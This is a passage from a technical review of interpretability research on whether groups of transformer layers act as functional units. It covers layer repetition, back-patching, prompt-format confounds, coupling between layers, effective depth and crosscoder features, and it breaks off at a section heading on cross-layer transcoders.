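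The best blocks in all their models lay about 40–60% of the way up the stack, close to Ng's. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) likewise reports that four-layer blocks in the middle are usually the best to repeat, in models further trained to loop them. Refinement can explain why a broad middle region benefits and why longer blocks bring diminishing returns. It also fits the large effect of layer 33, if that effect is real. It less easily explains Ng's first study, where repeating one middle layer almost never helped but repeating seven did.

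Running the layer block normally and then again with its layers in random order should distinguish the two explanations. The gain should disappear if the block is a true unit, but mostly remain if the gain comes from refinement. Hashmap's informal test with reversed layers was a rough version of this experiment, and its result favoured refinement.

### A second chance to retrieve a fact

Some questions need two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six models with 32 to 80 layers do this. They copied the vector for a token into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Lennon first appeared at the word "Imagine" around layer 8 on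 average, and the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 17.

A model can store both facts and still fail to answer the question. Biran and colleagues suggest that it sometimes identifies Lennon only after the layers that could have retrieved his spouse have run. They tested this with back-patching, which copies a token's vector from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the model from there. This is much like repeating the layers in between, but for only one token. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

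Those figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. They also report that questions the model already answered correctly stayed correct in 100% of cases, but again only one pair had to preserve the answer. Copying in a vector from an unrelated prompt would show how many of the corrections happened by chance. The locations of the successful copies are better evidence. At the end of the prompt, copying worked best from late layers into early ones, as one would expect if the model needs to return to layers that hold the missing fact.

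In this account, the repeated layers don't have to form a unit. The loop only has to start early enough to include the layers that hold the second fact. One could test this by supplying the missing link. If the prompt names John Lennon, only one fact remains to be found, so repetition should no longer help much. If the block is instead a unit that performs a general step of reasoning, repeating it should also improve answers to questions that have no missing link. Ng's arithmetic gains are a problem for the retrieval account because estimating a cube root doesn't obviously involve looking up one fact and then another.

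### Answers in the right format

Li and colleagues also trained a small network, called a router, to choose a program from the question alone. A router could be useful in practice, unlike the search. On the easiest questions, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 48.9% to 54.6%, and it improved the other models too.

Westerhoff and colleagues traced the gains they could reproduce to a problem with the prompt. It told the model to put its final answer in a box, and showed the box with the word "ANSWER" inside. On their questions, Qwen3-8B copied that word instead of giving an answer 43.8% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B usually started to explain its reasoning and reached the limit of 50 tokens before it wrote a box. Westerhoff and colleagues fixed both problems by adding one worked example, the sum 1 + 1. They also tried a single fixed program, which they chose on separate questions and then applied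 to every test question. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on the easiest questions, over three runs of the search:

| Prompt | Unmodified model | Change with router | Change with fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9% | +1.1 to +7.4 points | +34.3 to +43.0 points |
| With worked example | 54.2% | −3.9 to −2.1 points | −3.7 to −2.3 points |

The fixed program did far better than the router under the original prompt, so choosing a program for each question added nothing. The worked example did better than both. On questions where the unmodified model had given a real answer, neither the router nor the fixed program improved accuracy in any model. However, Westerhoff and colleagues could not fully explain the published results. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE had no comparable format problem, and the reproduction did not show the gains that Li and colleagues reported for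 these two models.

The effect can be misleading. On the second-hardest set of questions, a fixed program increased Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 16.6% to 33.4% by making the model answer before the 50-token limit. When Westerhoff and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the unmodified model scored 70.6%.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has up to ten lettered options, programs that corrected Qwen3-8B's answers often just favoured the correct letter. When Westerhoff and colleagues shuffled the options, these programs did worse than the unmodified model. A router trained on this benchmark proposed the same five programs for every question, and three of them gave nearly the same letter each time. The unmodified model plus four fixed letters scored as well as the five programs. The sweep that found the best layer block in Qwen3-8B also used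 MMLU-Pro, so the small gain from layers 18 to 22 needs the same check. The borders at layers 6 and 25 are less doubtful because they also appear in the comparison of predictions after each layer.

If a block is a true reasoning unit, repeating it should still help when the prompt includes a worked example, the model has room to finish its answer, and the options are in a new order. Repeating it should also correct answers that were readable but wrong. xlayn's large gain on logical deduction is an obvious candidate for these checks.

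### Selection among thousands of configurations

If repeating layers had no effect and chance moved each score on a 16-question test by about 0.04, the best of 2,080 independent configurations would appear to gain about 0.14. Overlapping layer blocks are not independent, so the apparent gain would be smaller, but it could still be similar in size to the gains in Ng's search.

Ng's retest shows how much selection can matter. The best combination in the search repeated 31 layers and gained 0.2397 over the two tests. The best single block, layers 24 to 34, gained 0.2104. No configuration can have gained more than 0.1288 on the larger tests, because the highest scorer would have been in the final table however many layers it repeated. The arithmetic test also left little room for improvement. The unmodified model scored 0.8763 on it in the single-layer sweep, so the largest possible gain was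 0.1237, and repeating layers 24 to 34 gained 0.1203. If repeating any of several blocks brings the score close to the maximum, the test can't show which block is best.

Luck could explain even more of the gain when programs are chosen for individual questions. Westerhoff and colleagues ranked programs by how many questions they solved and kept the top 100 for each model and difficulty level. On average, 72% of questions were solved by at least one of the 100, compared with 28% by the normal layer order. That amounts to correcting 61% of the wrong answers. If each program had an independent 1% chance of correcting any given wrong answer, 100 of them would correct 63%. Real programs are not independent and the 1% is only an illustration, so this doesn't prove that the corrections were accidental. There is also some evidence that luck wasn't the whole explanation, since the five best programs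 solved 43% of new questions between them, compared with 37% for five random samples from the unmodified model. The 25 best programs for one set of questions each changed a single run of layers, but these runs were in many different places, mostly away from layers 6 and 25. This fits a broad region in which many small changes can help.

Selection can produce false borders even when the gain is real. If blocks starting at layers 44, 45 and 46 all improve a model equally, one will still score highest on 16 questions, and its first and last layers will look like the edges of a unit. Ng's success on the leaderboard doesn't rule this out for layers 45 to 51. One test could divide a large set of questions in two, run the whole search separately on each half and compare the borders. A second could apply thousands of random changes of the same size to the residual stream, pick the best on one half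 of the questions and test it on the other. Ng has published the search program and the question sets for the second study, so the first test needs little more than computing time.

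## How much layers compute only together

If a layer block is a separate unit, its layers should depend on each other more than on the layers around them, and cutting the stack at the block's borders should not split a computation. Repeating layers tests this only indirectly. Kim and Lim measured the dependence directly in small groups of neighbouring layers and found a lot of it. Other researchers, some using nearly the same formula, found that later layers depend very little on one another.

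### The joint part of an update

Kim and Lim run a group of layers in every possible combination and skip the rest of the group each time. Two layers give four runs. If F is the residual stream at the end of a run, the joint part of the two layers' work is

U = F(both) − F(first) − F(second) + F(neither)

In a simple example, the stream holds a single number, h = 1. The first layer adds g_1(h) = h and the second adds g_2(h) = h².

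| Layers that run | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| First | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Second | 1 + 1² | 2 |
| Both | 2 + 2² | 6 |

So U = 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. The same number comes from g_2(h + g_1(h)) − g_2(h) = 4 − 1, because the second layer adds 4 after the first layer has run and would have added 1 without it. The final 6 is the sum of the starting value of 1, the 1 that each layer adds alone, and the 3 that needs both layers.

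For a larger group T, the formula becomes an alternating sum over every subset S of the group:

U_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F(S)

We add the result of a run of the model if it leaves out an even number of layers and subtract it if it leaves out an odd number. With three layers, this cancels everything that single layers and pairs can explain. Suppose layers 1 and 2 each write a flag into the stream, and layer 3 adds 1 only if both flags are present. The three-layer part is then 1. If layer 3 instead adds 1 for each flag present, the three-layer part is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, since pairs of layers explain the whole result. Kim and Lim call U_T the connected component.

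To compare layers of different strength, they divide the size of U_T by the size of the update from the group's last layer when the whole group runs. That gives 3/4 = 0.75 in the first example. The result can exceed 1, so it is not a share. If a layer would add 5 on its own but adds only 1 after its predecessor, the joint part is −4 and the normalised value is 4/1 = 4.

### Growth during training

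Kim and Lim measured every run of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models with 16 to 32 layers, using Wikipedia text. The developers of these models had released checkpoints from during training. The table gives the average normalised value at the first and last checkpoint for four of the models:

| Model | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.06 → 0.58 | 0.03 → 0.72 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
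| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.03 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.32 | 0.04 → 0.32 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The value rose in all 35 combinations of model and group size, by a factor of 1.62 to 64.4. In Pythia-1.4B, the rise began only after about 2 billion tokens of training. The results for pairs are the most convincing evidence that a layer's update depends on the layer before it. On average, the first layer of a trained pair changes the second layer's update by more than half of that update's size.

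The values for large groups are harder to interpret. A six-layer sum combines 32 versions of the last layer's update. If each version had an independent random deviation of 25%, the sum would have a relative size of about 0.25 × √32 ≈ 1.4 even without any six-step computation, which matches the value for Pythia-6.9B. Many of the runs also give a layer input unlike any it received in training, as Kim and Lim acknowledge.

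Gradual refinement can also produce high values. Suppose the stream should reach 10 and each layer closes half of the remaining gap. Starting from 0, the first layer adds 5 and the second adds 2.5, but the second would have added 5 if the first had been absent. The joint part is −2.5 and the normalised value is 1. The normalised value is exactly 1 for groups of every size, even though the layers are identical and don't form separate units. If each layer closed only a tenth of the gap, the value for a pair would be 0.11. Kim and Lim's results are therefore good evidence against independent layers and against a long series of tiny corrections, but they are consistent with refinement in larger steps.

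### Deleting the joint part

A large joint part might still be irrelevant to the model's output. Kim and Lim tested this by subtracting U from the stream just after the last layer of a group and letting the remaining layers run. In the example with h², this would turn the 6 into a 3. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same size at the same place. They measured the damage in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The table shows how many times higher perplexity became after each deletion, with the joint part first and the random vector second:

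| Model | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.6 / 3.0 | 809 / 2.0 | 63.0 / 5.4 | 1,472 / 162 | 1,253 / 898 |
| OLMo-1B | 218 / 18.6 | 2.5 / 1.9 | 4.0 / 2.1 | 3.9 / 3.6 | 19.8 / 7.8 |
| Amber-7B | 2.3 / 1.20 | 1.8 / 1.05 | 1.1 / 1.04 | 2.7 / 1.09 | 1.8 / 1.20 |

Deleting the joint part did more damage than the random-vector control in all 35 comparisons, though the margins for Amber-7B were narrow. The joint part clearly matters to the output, but it is less clear whether it matters more than the rest of what a layer writes. A random vector is a weak control because, in a stream with 4,096 dimensions, it is almost at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. Subtracting an equally large piece of the layer's independent update would be a fairer comparison.

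The figures also vary erratically, going from 6.6 to 809 and back down to 63 in one model. Kim and Lim don't say how they combined the results for different positions in the stack. If they averaged them, a few positions with extreme results could dominate the figure.

An experiment on speeding up models suggests that this may have happened. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) ran neighbouring layers in parallel on the same input. Two such layers produce h + g_1(h) + g_2(h), which is the normal result minus U. Doing this to 13 pairs at once in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, from layer 4 to layer 29, raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1, a factor of about 1.5. In Amber-7B, which has the same depth and a similar size, Kim and Lim's pair deletions raised perplexity by a factor of 2.3.

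The results most likely differ because Calvo González and colleagues left the first few layers alone. Kim and Lim's map of Pythia-410M shows the strongest coupling in a band of fairly early layers, so a few early pairs could account for much of the damage Kim and Lim found. Calvo González and colleagues also ran layers 17 to 27 in parallel, which removes the joint parts of every size within that stretch, and perplexity rose only to 9.3. Like Sun and colleagues' shuffling, this test doesn't rule out a unit that a model needs only for certain problems.

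### Choosing layers to remove

Gromov and colleagues chose layers to remove by how similar their input and output were. Kim and Lim compared this kind of criterion with their own measure, using centred kernel alignment (CKA) for similarity. CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange the same tokens, ignoring rotation and scale. In all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to have smaller joint parts, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66.

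They then removed blocks of two, three or four consecutive layers and checked how well each measure had ranked the damage. Similarity ranked two-layer blocks better in five of the seven models, but the joint part ranked four-layer blocks better in six. That makes sense, because similarity compares only two layers at a time. When the measures were used to pick a single block to remove, similarity picked the less damaging one in 14 of 21 cases and the joint part did in six. In the remaining case they picked the same block. Amber-7B was the main exception. Removing the two layers that similarity recommended raised its perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least coupled pair raised it to 23.8.

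A model may need both layers of a weakly coupled pair, because each can do essential work that doesn't depend on the other. Layers 1 and 2 were the least coupled pair in Pythia-1B, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. So even where the stack can be cut without splitting a computation, the layers next to the cut may be essential.

Another way to test Ng's recipe is to remove layers separately and then together. If the recipe is right, losing one step should do as much harm as losing several. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports the opposite for two neighbouring MLP parts in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Removing the first lowered the model's preference for correct answers by 0.374, and removing the second lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum, because each part partly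 compensates for the loss of the other. Other early MLP parts in the same circuit behaved like a chain, so a short run of layers can contain both kinds of dependence.

### Weak dependence in the later layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, ran the rest, and measured how much each later layer's update changed relative to its normal size. For two neighbouring layers, the formula for this change is the same as Kim and Lim's normalised U. Csordás and his colleagues ran the test on ten grade-school mathematics problems and kept the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that a rare but important dependence would still show.

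Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, although it affected the model's prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. Csordás, Manning and Potts conclude that the later layers do important work, but mostly independently. When they skipped a second-half layer only for earlier tokens, later tokens were almost unaffected, except with a few layers at the very top. Any intermediate result that later tokens need must therefore come mainly from the first half.

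This fits poorly with Ng's best-known example, layers 45 to 51 of Qwen2-72B. That model has 80 layers, as does Llama 3.1 70B, so the example lies in the second half. If Qwen2-72B behaves like Llama, those seven layers barely build on each other's results, whereas steps in a recipe normally would. Nobody seems to have run the test on Qwen2-72B itself, but *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* reports the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports it in most of the protein models it tested and found that it was stronger in larger models.

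Csordás, Manning and Potts also removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread through the layers between. They found scattered pairs of layers that interact strongly, and the two layers in a pair were not always close together. If the layers formed compact units, strong interactions should cluster among neighbouring layers.

Averaging explains part of the apparent conflict with Kim and Lim, because their headline numbers combine early and late layers, and the coupling in their map is strongest early on. But it can't explain all of it. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the skipping test to small models and counted how many pairs in the last three quarters of the layers scored above 0.45. In a standard 32-layer model, about 1% did. That is roughly three of some 280 pairs, so most of the 23 pairs of direct neighbours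 scored no higher than 0.45. Kim and Lim's average for neighbours in the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B is 0.54. If the later 23 pairs in that model averaged 0.3, the first eight would have to average about 1.2, which is hard to believe.

Training length may explain some of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues trained on about 8 billion tokens, while Kim and Lim's Pythia models had been trained on 134 billion, and coupling grew during that training. The models also differ in design, and the teams may have averaged over tokens differently. Running both measurements on one checkpoint would show how much real disagreement remains.

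Wang and colleagues' main finding is that weak dependence in the later layers is a consequence of how layers connect. They tested one alternative that gives each layer a learned mixture of all earlier layers' outputs (Full AttnRes) and another that keeps several residual streams and mixes them (HC):

| Design, 32 layers | Later pairs above 0.45 | Later swaps that change the loss by over 15% | Loss with 16 layers → 32 narrower layers |
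|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 1% | about 8% | 2.759 → 2.782 |
| HC | about 7% | about 35% | 2.729 → 2.699 |
| Full AttnRes | about 16% | about 46% | 2.751 → 2.718 |

With the number of parameters held roughly constant, making the models deeper and narrower worsened the standard one and improved the other two. Wang and colleagues note that large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 already use related designs, so conclusions about Llama or Pythia may not apply to them.

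A version of AttnRes that uses fewer resources saves a running total at eight fixed boundaries. Wang and colleagues took this setting from Kimi K3 and the design's original paper. In their small models, the stream changed smoothly between boundaries and sharply across them. Designers can therefore create boundaries between groups of layers, but a sharp change in the vectors doesn't show that each group has its own function.

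### Measures of effective depth

Many studies use a single number, effective depth, to describe how much of its layer stack a model uses. This number depends heavily on how it is defined. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* puts the effective depth of Qwen2.5-32B on grade-school mathematics at layer 46, 57 or 59 out of 64, depending on the measure. For one small model, a single measure gave layer 1 on those problems and layer 24 on competition mathematics.

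Measures based on similarity have a further problem. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculate how many distinct states the stream passes through, judging by how similar it is at different layers. Even if every layer wrote in a completely new direction, a model with L layers would score only

2L / (L + 1)

which is 1.94 for 32 layers and less than 2 for any number of layers, because each state still contains all the earlier updates. Their models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues warn that such scores don't show that layers are unused. They don't show whether one layer needs another's result, either.

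*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses "coupling" in a different sense. It reports that layers, especially neighbouring ones, come to respond to small changes in the stream along similar directions, and that models where this effect is stronger score better on benchmarks. But two layers can act alike without either depending on the other, so this result also doesn't measure how much layers compute only together.

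*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) challenges Kim and Lim more directly. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turned the stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens, and successive updates had little in common. In a separate set of models, the part of the loss that depends on depth fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth. Liu and colleagues think that most layers perform the same function in similar, imperfect ways, and that adding more layers averages out the errors. Layers that only helped average out errors wouldn't need each other's results, yet Kim and Lim found a value of 0.62 for neighbouring pairs in Pythia-410M. Kim and Lim's test is better evidence on this point, because angles and losses don't show how removing one layer would change what another writes.

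Liu and colleagues allow for groups of layers where each group has its own role, with averaging inside the group. This is probably the most plausible form for units in a standard transformer. It is quite different from Ng's recipe, though, because the layers in such a group would be near substitutes for one another.

Researchers also disagree about whether harder problems use more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts found no evidence that they do. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested models on short family stories that require two to ten reasoning steps, such as working out that a wife's son's brother is also a son. The answer was always a single token, so the models could not write out intermediate steps. Some larger models reached plausible answers several layers earlier on the easier stories. When stories required more steps, models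 generally began combining information from different tokens at earlier layers. The effects were limited in ordinary pretrained models and clearer after training on the task. A reasoning unit with fixed borders should start at the same layer however many steps a story requires, so the earlier start fits a flexible region better.

### Where a border would show

If layers 45 to 51 were a unit, coupling should be strong in groups of layers inside the block and weaker in groups that cross either border. Coupling across the borders would still be above zero, because the unit needs input from earlier layers. If layer 44 finishes a result that layer 45 reads, that pair will be strongly coupled too. A dip in coupling could also come from something other than a border, such as one layer that writes very little.

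Kim and Lim didn't look for such dips. Their map of Pythia-410M shows a single broad band of strong coupling and no obvious series of separate groups, which is mild evidence against units. But the map averages over ordinary Wikipedia text, where an arithmetic unit would hardly be used. They also measured only neighbouring layers, so they would miss a circuit with steps in layers 5, 30 and 48. In a 32-layer model, just 31 of the 496 pairs of layers are neighbours.

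Their groups have at most six layers, one fewer than Ng's block, but measuring a group of seven takes only 128 runs. Someone could measure coupling in every group of two to seven neighbouring layers in Qwen2-72B, first on arithmetic problems and then on social situations from EQ-Bench. If Ng is right, coupling should dip near layers 45 and 52 on at least one of the two tasks. If it instead rises and falls smoothly through the middle layers, there is no more reason to place a boundary at layer 45 than at layer 42.

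## Whether learned features belong to one layer or to several

Skipping or deleting whole layers shows only the combined effect of everything those layers do. Researchers can look more closely with a sparse dictionary, which expresses each of a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. If a block of layers is a functional unit, many features should appear or disappear at its borders.

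### One dictionary for every layer

The usual dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, which covers a single layer. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the directions of the active features, scaled by their activity, to rebuild the layer's vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any token. If a feature is present in layers 10 and 11, two separate autoencoders each have to learn it, and researchers then have to match the copies.

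A crosscoder is one dictionary for many layers. If a_l is the model's vector at layer l, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature activities from all L layers together:

f = ReLU(E_1 a_1 + E_2 a_2 + … + E_L a_L + b)

It then rebuilds each layer from that same list, using separate decoder weights for each layer:

â_l = D_l f + c_l

Here b and c_l are learned constants. The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a penalty for every active feature:

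loss = Σ_l |a_l − â_l|² + λ Σ_i f_i (|D_1,i| + … + |D_L,i|)

where |D_l,i| is the length of feature i's direction in layer l and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature with activity 2 and a direction of length 1 in each of three layers adds 6λ to the loss, exactly as much as three single-layer features of the same strength. Merging copies therefore earns no discount on the penalty, but it frees space in the dictionary for other features.

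In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features are each present at five successive layers and combine into a third, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate autoencoders for each layer would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

A crosscoder trained on an 18-layer model had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. To reach the same loss, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute at large budgets, because each of its features has weights for every layer. A crosscoder feature takes 18 times as much compute to train as an autoencoder feature, so if both methods trained for equally long, twice the compute would train only a ninth as many features. The layers evidently contain much of the same information.

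### Windows of different lengths

Lindsey and colleagues also trained versions in which each feature could use only a window of K neighbouring layers. K = 1 gives separate autoencoders, and K = 18 gives the full crosscoder. The loss changed almost in a straight line as the windows grew, with no obvious bend at any length. If the model consisted of seven-layer units whose features stayed inside them, the loss should have improved quickly until the windows were about seven layers long and then levelled off.

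This is good evidence against a standard block size, and nobody had selected the layers for their effect on a benchmark. It is weaker evidence against units of varied lengths, because a mixture of three-layer and nine-layer units would blur the bend. The experiment also measures how many layers features last, which can differ from how many layers the model takes to compute them. For example, a seven-layer unit could write a result that stays in the residual stream until the last layer.

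Another crosscoder covered ten evenly spaced layers in each of three models of different sizes. Lindsey and colleagues sorted its features into four groups by the layers in which they were strong. One group was strong in the early layers of all three models, and another in the late layers. A third was strong in the middle of the smallest model, and the fourth in the middle of the two larger ones. The researchers chose the number of groups, so it isn't evidence of four stages, but the result fits broad stages whose middle part changes with model size.

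### Features that fade and turn

Most features in the 18-layer crosscoder had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones on either side. Some dropped off suddenly, but many faded gradually, and a good number stayed fairly strong in most or all layers. In a sample of 36 random features, a feature's decoder vectors pointed in far more similar directions across layers than chance would produce, but the directions still changed substantially, even where the feature remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues found a likely cause when they compared the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. Many features were present in both, but their directions were only loosely similar, so the MLP seems to change a feature's direction as it passes the feature on.

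When layers 45 to 51 run twice, layer 45 receives features on the second pass in the directions they have after layer 51. If those directions have drifted only a little, layer 45 can still read them. Longer loops should be riskier because the directions can drift further, which may be one reason why repeating too many layers does harm.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one ordinary autoencoder on the vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. The autoencoder can match a feature across layers only if its direction stays about the same, but it can show at which layers the feature is active for a particular token. A crosscoder can't show this because it computes one activity per feature for all the layers together.

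Over ten million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for any one token a feature was usually active at only one. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. For a single token, the variance in the layer where a feature was active was about 1–10% of the variance across all tokens. At 4%, a feature whose active layer has a standard deviation of five layers across all tokens would have a standard deviation of about one layer for a single token.

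Drift could explain this result, since a feature whose direction turns far enough will look like a different feature. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with a tuned lens, a learned transformation that converts each layer's vectors into the format of the last layer, but the overall results stayed much the same. Their autoencoder also allowed only 32 active features per vector, so a feature could still be present in the stream but no longer count as active when 32 others became stronger.

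This finding casts some doubt on the gradual fading in the crosscoder. A crosscoder feature has the same decoder lengths for every text, so if the model computes a feature at layer 6 in some texts and layer 12 in others, the crosscoder may show one smooth hump even though the feature appears abruptly each time. Smooth averages still make fixed borders less likely, because a feature that starts at different layers in different texts doesn't belong to a fixed block.

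### Persistence, amplification and joint computation

A feature can span several layers for three reasons. It may persist because one layer writes it and nothing removes it. Later layers may amplify it by reading it and adding more of the same. Or several layers may compute it jointly, each producing part of it from the original inputs, which is the only one of the three cases that is cross-layer superposition.

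Suppose a feature has strength 3 after layer 13. The table gives its strength after each layer, first in the normal model and then without layer 11's contribution:

| Cause | Layers 10, 11, 12, 13 | Without layer 11's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence: layer 11 writes all of it | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Amplification: layer 11 writes 1, and each later layer adds 1 if it finds the feature | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
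| Joint computation: each layer computes 1 from the inputs | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 2 |

Amplification and joint computation produce identical activations in the normal model, so no dictionary trained only on those activations can distinguish them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call for circuit analysis to settle the question.

There is good reason to expect layers to amplify features, because each layer rescales its input from the residual stream, which grows with depth. If the stream doubles in length over ten layers, a feature has to double too, or later layers will read it at half strength. Ameisen and colleagues found this growth in their 18-layer model, along with groups of similar features that activate each other in successive layers.

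Single layers also seem to produce new features. When Lindsey and colleagues compared the stream before an MLP with the MLP's output, they found three clear groups of features: those present only before the MLP, those present in both, and those present only in the output. One feature found only in the output responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and drew on earlier features for the individual words. The features present in both are ambiguous, because they would include amplified features as well as jointly computed ones. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues, in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, report similar variety between neighbouring layers. Many features pass through unchanged, some are roughly logical combinations of earlier ones, and some become more specialised.

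*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) offers some support for one-layer features. It examines transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input, in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Many of the transcoders' features were effectively single neurons. In late layers, these features accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' success at reproducing how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. A neuron belongs to one layer, so an operation that one neuron performs is complete there. But a neuron could instead perform one layer's part of a larger operation, and a transcoder trained on a single layer would not reveal the rest.

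In one informal experiment, researchers suspected that earlier layers build some features jointly, and that autoencoders miss these features until they are complete. They looked for the unfinished features in the autoencoders' errors, the part of the residual stream that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They gave Gemma 2-2B phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to be plural. Replacing the errors at the last token with average values in all but the last two layers cut performance on the task to 13% of normal. Restoring about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 brought it back to roughly 80%. This is consistent with earlier layers building the features jointly, but restoring the finished features would repair the damage however the model had computed them. The errors might also contain ordinary features that the autoencoders never learned.

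### How many layers a crosscoder feature reads

A crosscoder feature with a decoder vector in every layer need not use information from every layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this on eight middle layers of four small models. For each feature they calculated

coherence = (sum over layers) / (largest value for any one layer)

which runs from 1, if a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, if all layers count equally. Applied to the lengths of the decoder vectors, the formula gave more than 7 on average. They then set one layer's input to zero, measured how much the feature's activity changed, and repeated this for each layer. Applied to those changes, the formula gave only about 2.

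Demou and colleagues conclude that a typical crosscoder feature depends on one or two layers, and that researchers who judged features by their decoder vectors had been misled. A score of 2 can also come from one dominant layer and seven weak ones, for example when the change is 70% for one layer and 10% for each of the others.

Their fix has two parts. An ordinary crosscoder sets a feature's weights for each layer independently. In an fmxcoder, the encoder weight that connects coordinate j of layer l to feature i is

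E_(j,i,l) = Tr(A_j B_i C_l)

where A_j, B_i and C_l are small matrices and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of their product. All features share the matrices for coordinates and layers, so training can't adjust one layer's weights in isolation. The decoder has the same form. The other part is masking, which hides each layer's input with a probability of 5% during training while still requiring the dictionary to rebuild all eight layers. At least one layer is hidden for about a third of tokens, so a feature that reads only one layer will sometimes fail.

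The table shows how well the best single feature identified a text's class, as an F1 score averaged over six tasks. An F1 score is high only if the feature is active for most texts in the class and few outside it.

| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Shared matrices | Shared matrices and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
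| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Shared matrices alone gave the best classification scores, but coherence stayed at about 2. Coherence roughly doubled only when Demou and colleagues added masking, which lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points. Better classification therefore didn't come from reading more layers. Compared with the standard crosscoder, the full method also cut reconstruction error by about a quarter to a half, and an AI judge counted 3 to 13 times as many meaningful features. Demou and colleagues give no such count for shared matrices without masking. All the main results come from single training runs.

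The coherence scores describe the dictionary rather than the model. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, an encoder can read it from any one of them, but the decoder still has to rebuild it in all eight, which produces the observed combination of narrow reading and wide writing. One feature in Gemma 2-2B that detects digits scored 1.0 for reading and 5.8 for its decoder vectors, as expected if the digit were available at most of the layers. These crosscoders also limit the number of active features directly, without Lindsey and colleagues' penalty on decoder length, so nothing discourages long decoder vectors in layers where a feature matters little.

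The features that survive masking are more informative. One feature for US states and cities scored 6.9 out of 8, and another for words of advocacy such as "lobbying" scored 7.1. An encoder can spread its reading this widely only if the information is available at most of the eight layers. This is good evidence that such concepts persist through the middle of a small model, but it doesn't show that several layers compute them jointly.

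How much features appear to share neurons also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that, in a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average 30% of the neuron's total input from features. Adding a penalty when training the dictionary raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same activations about equally well but differ in how much their features overlap.

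### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

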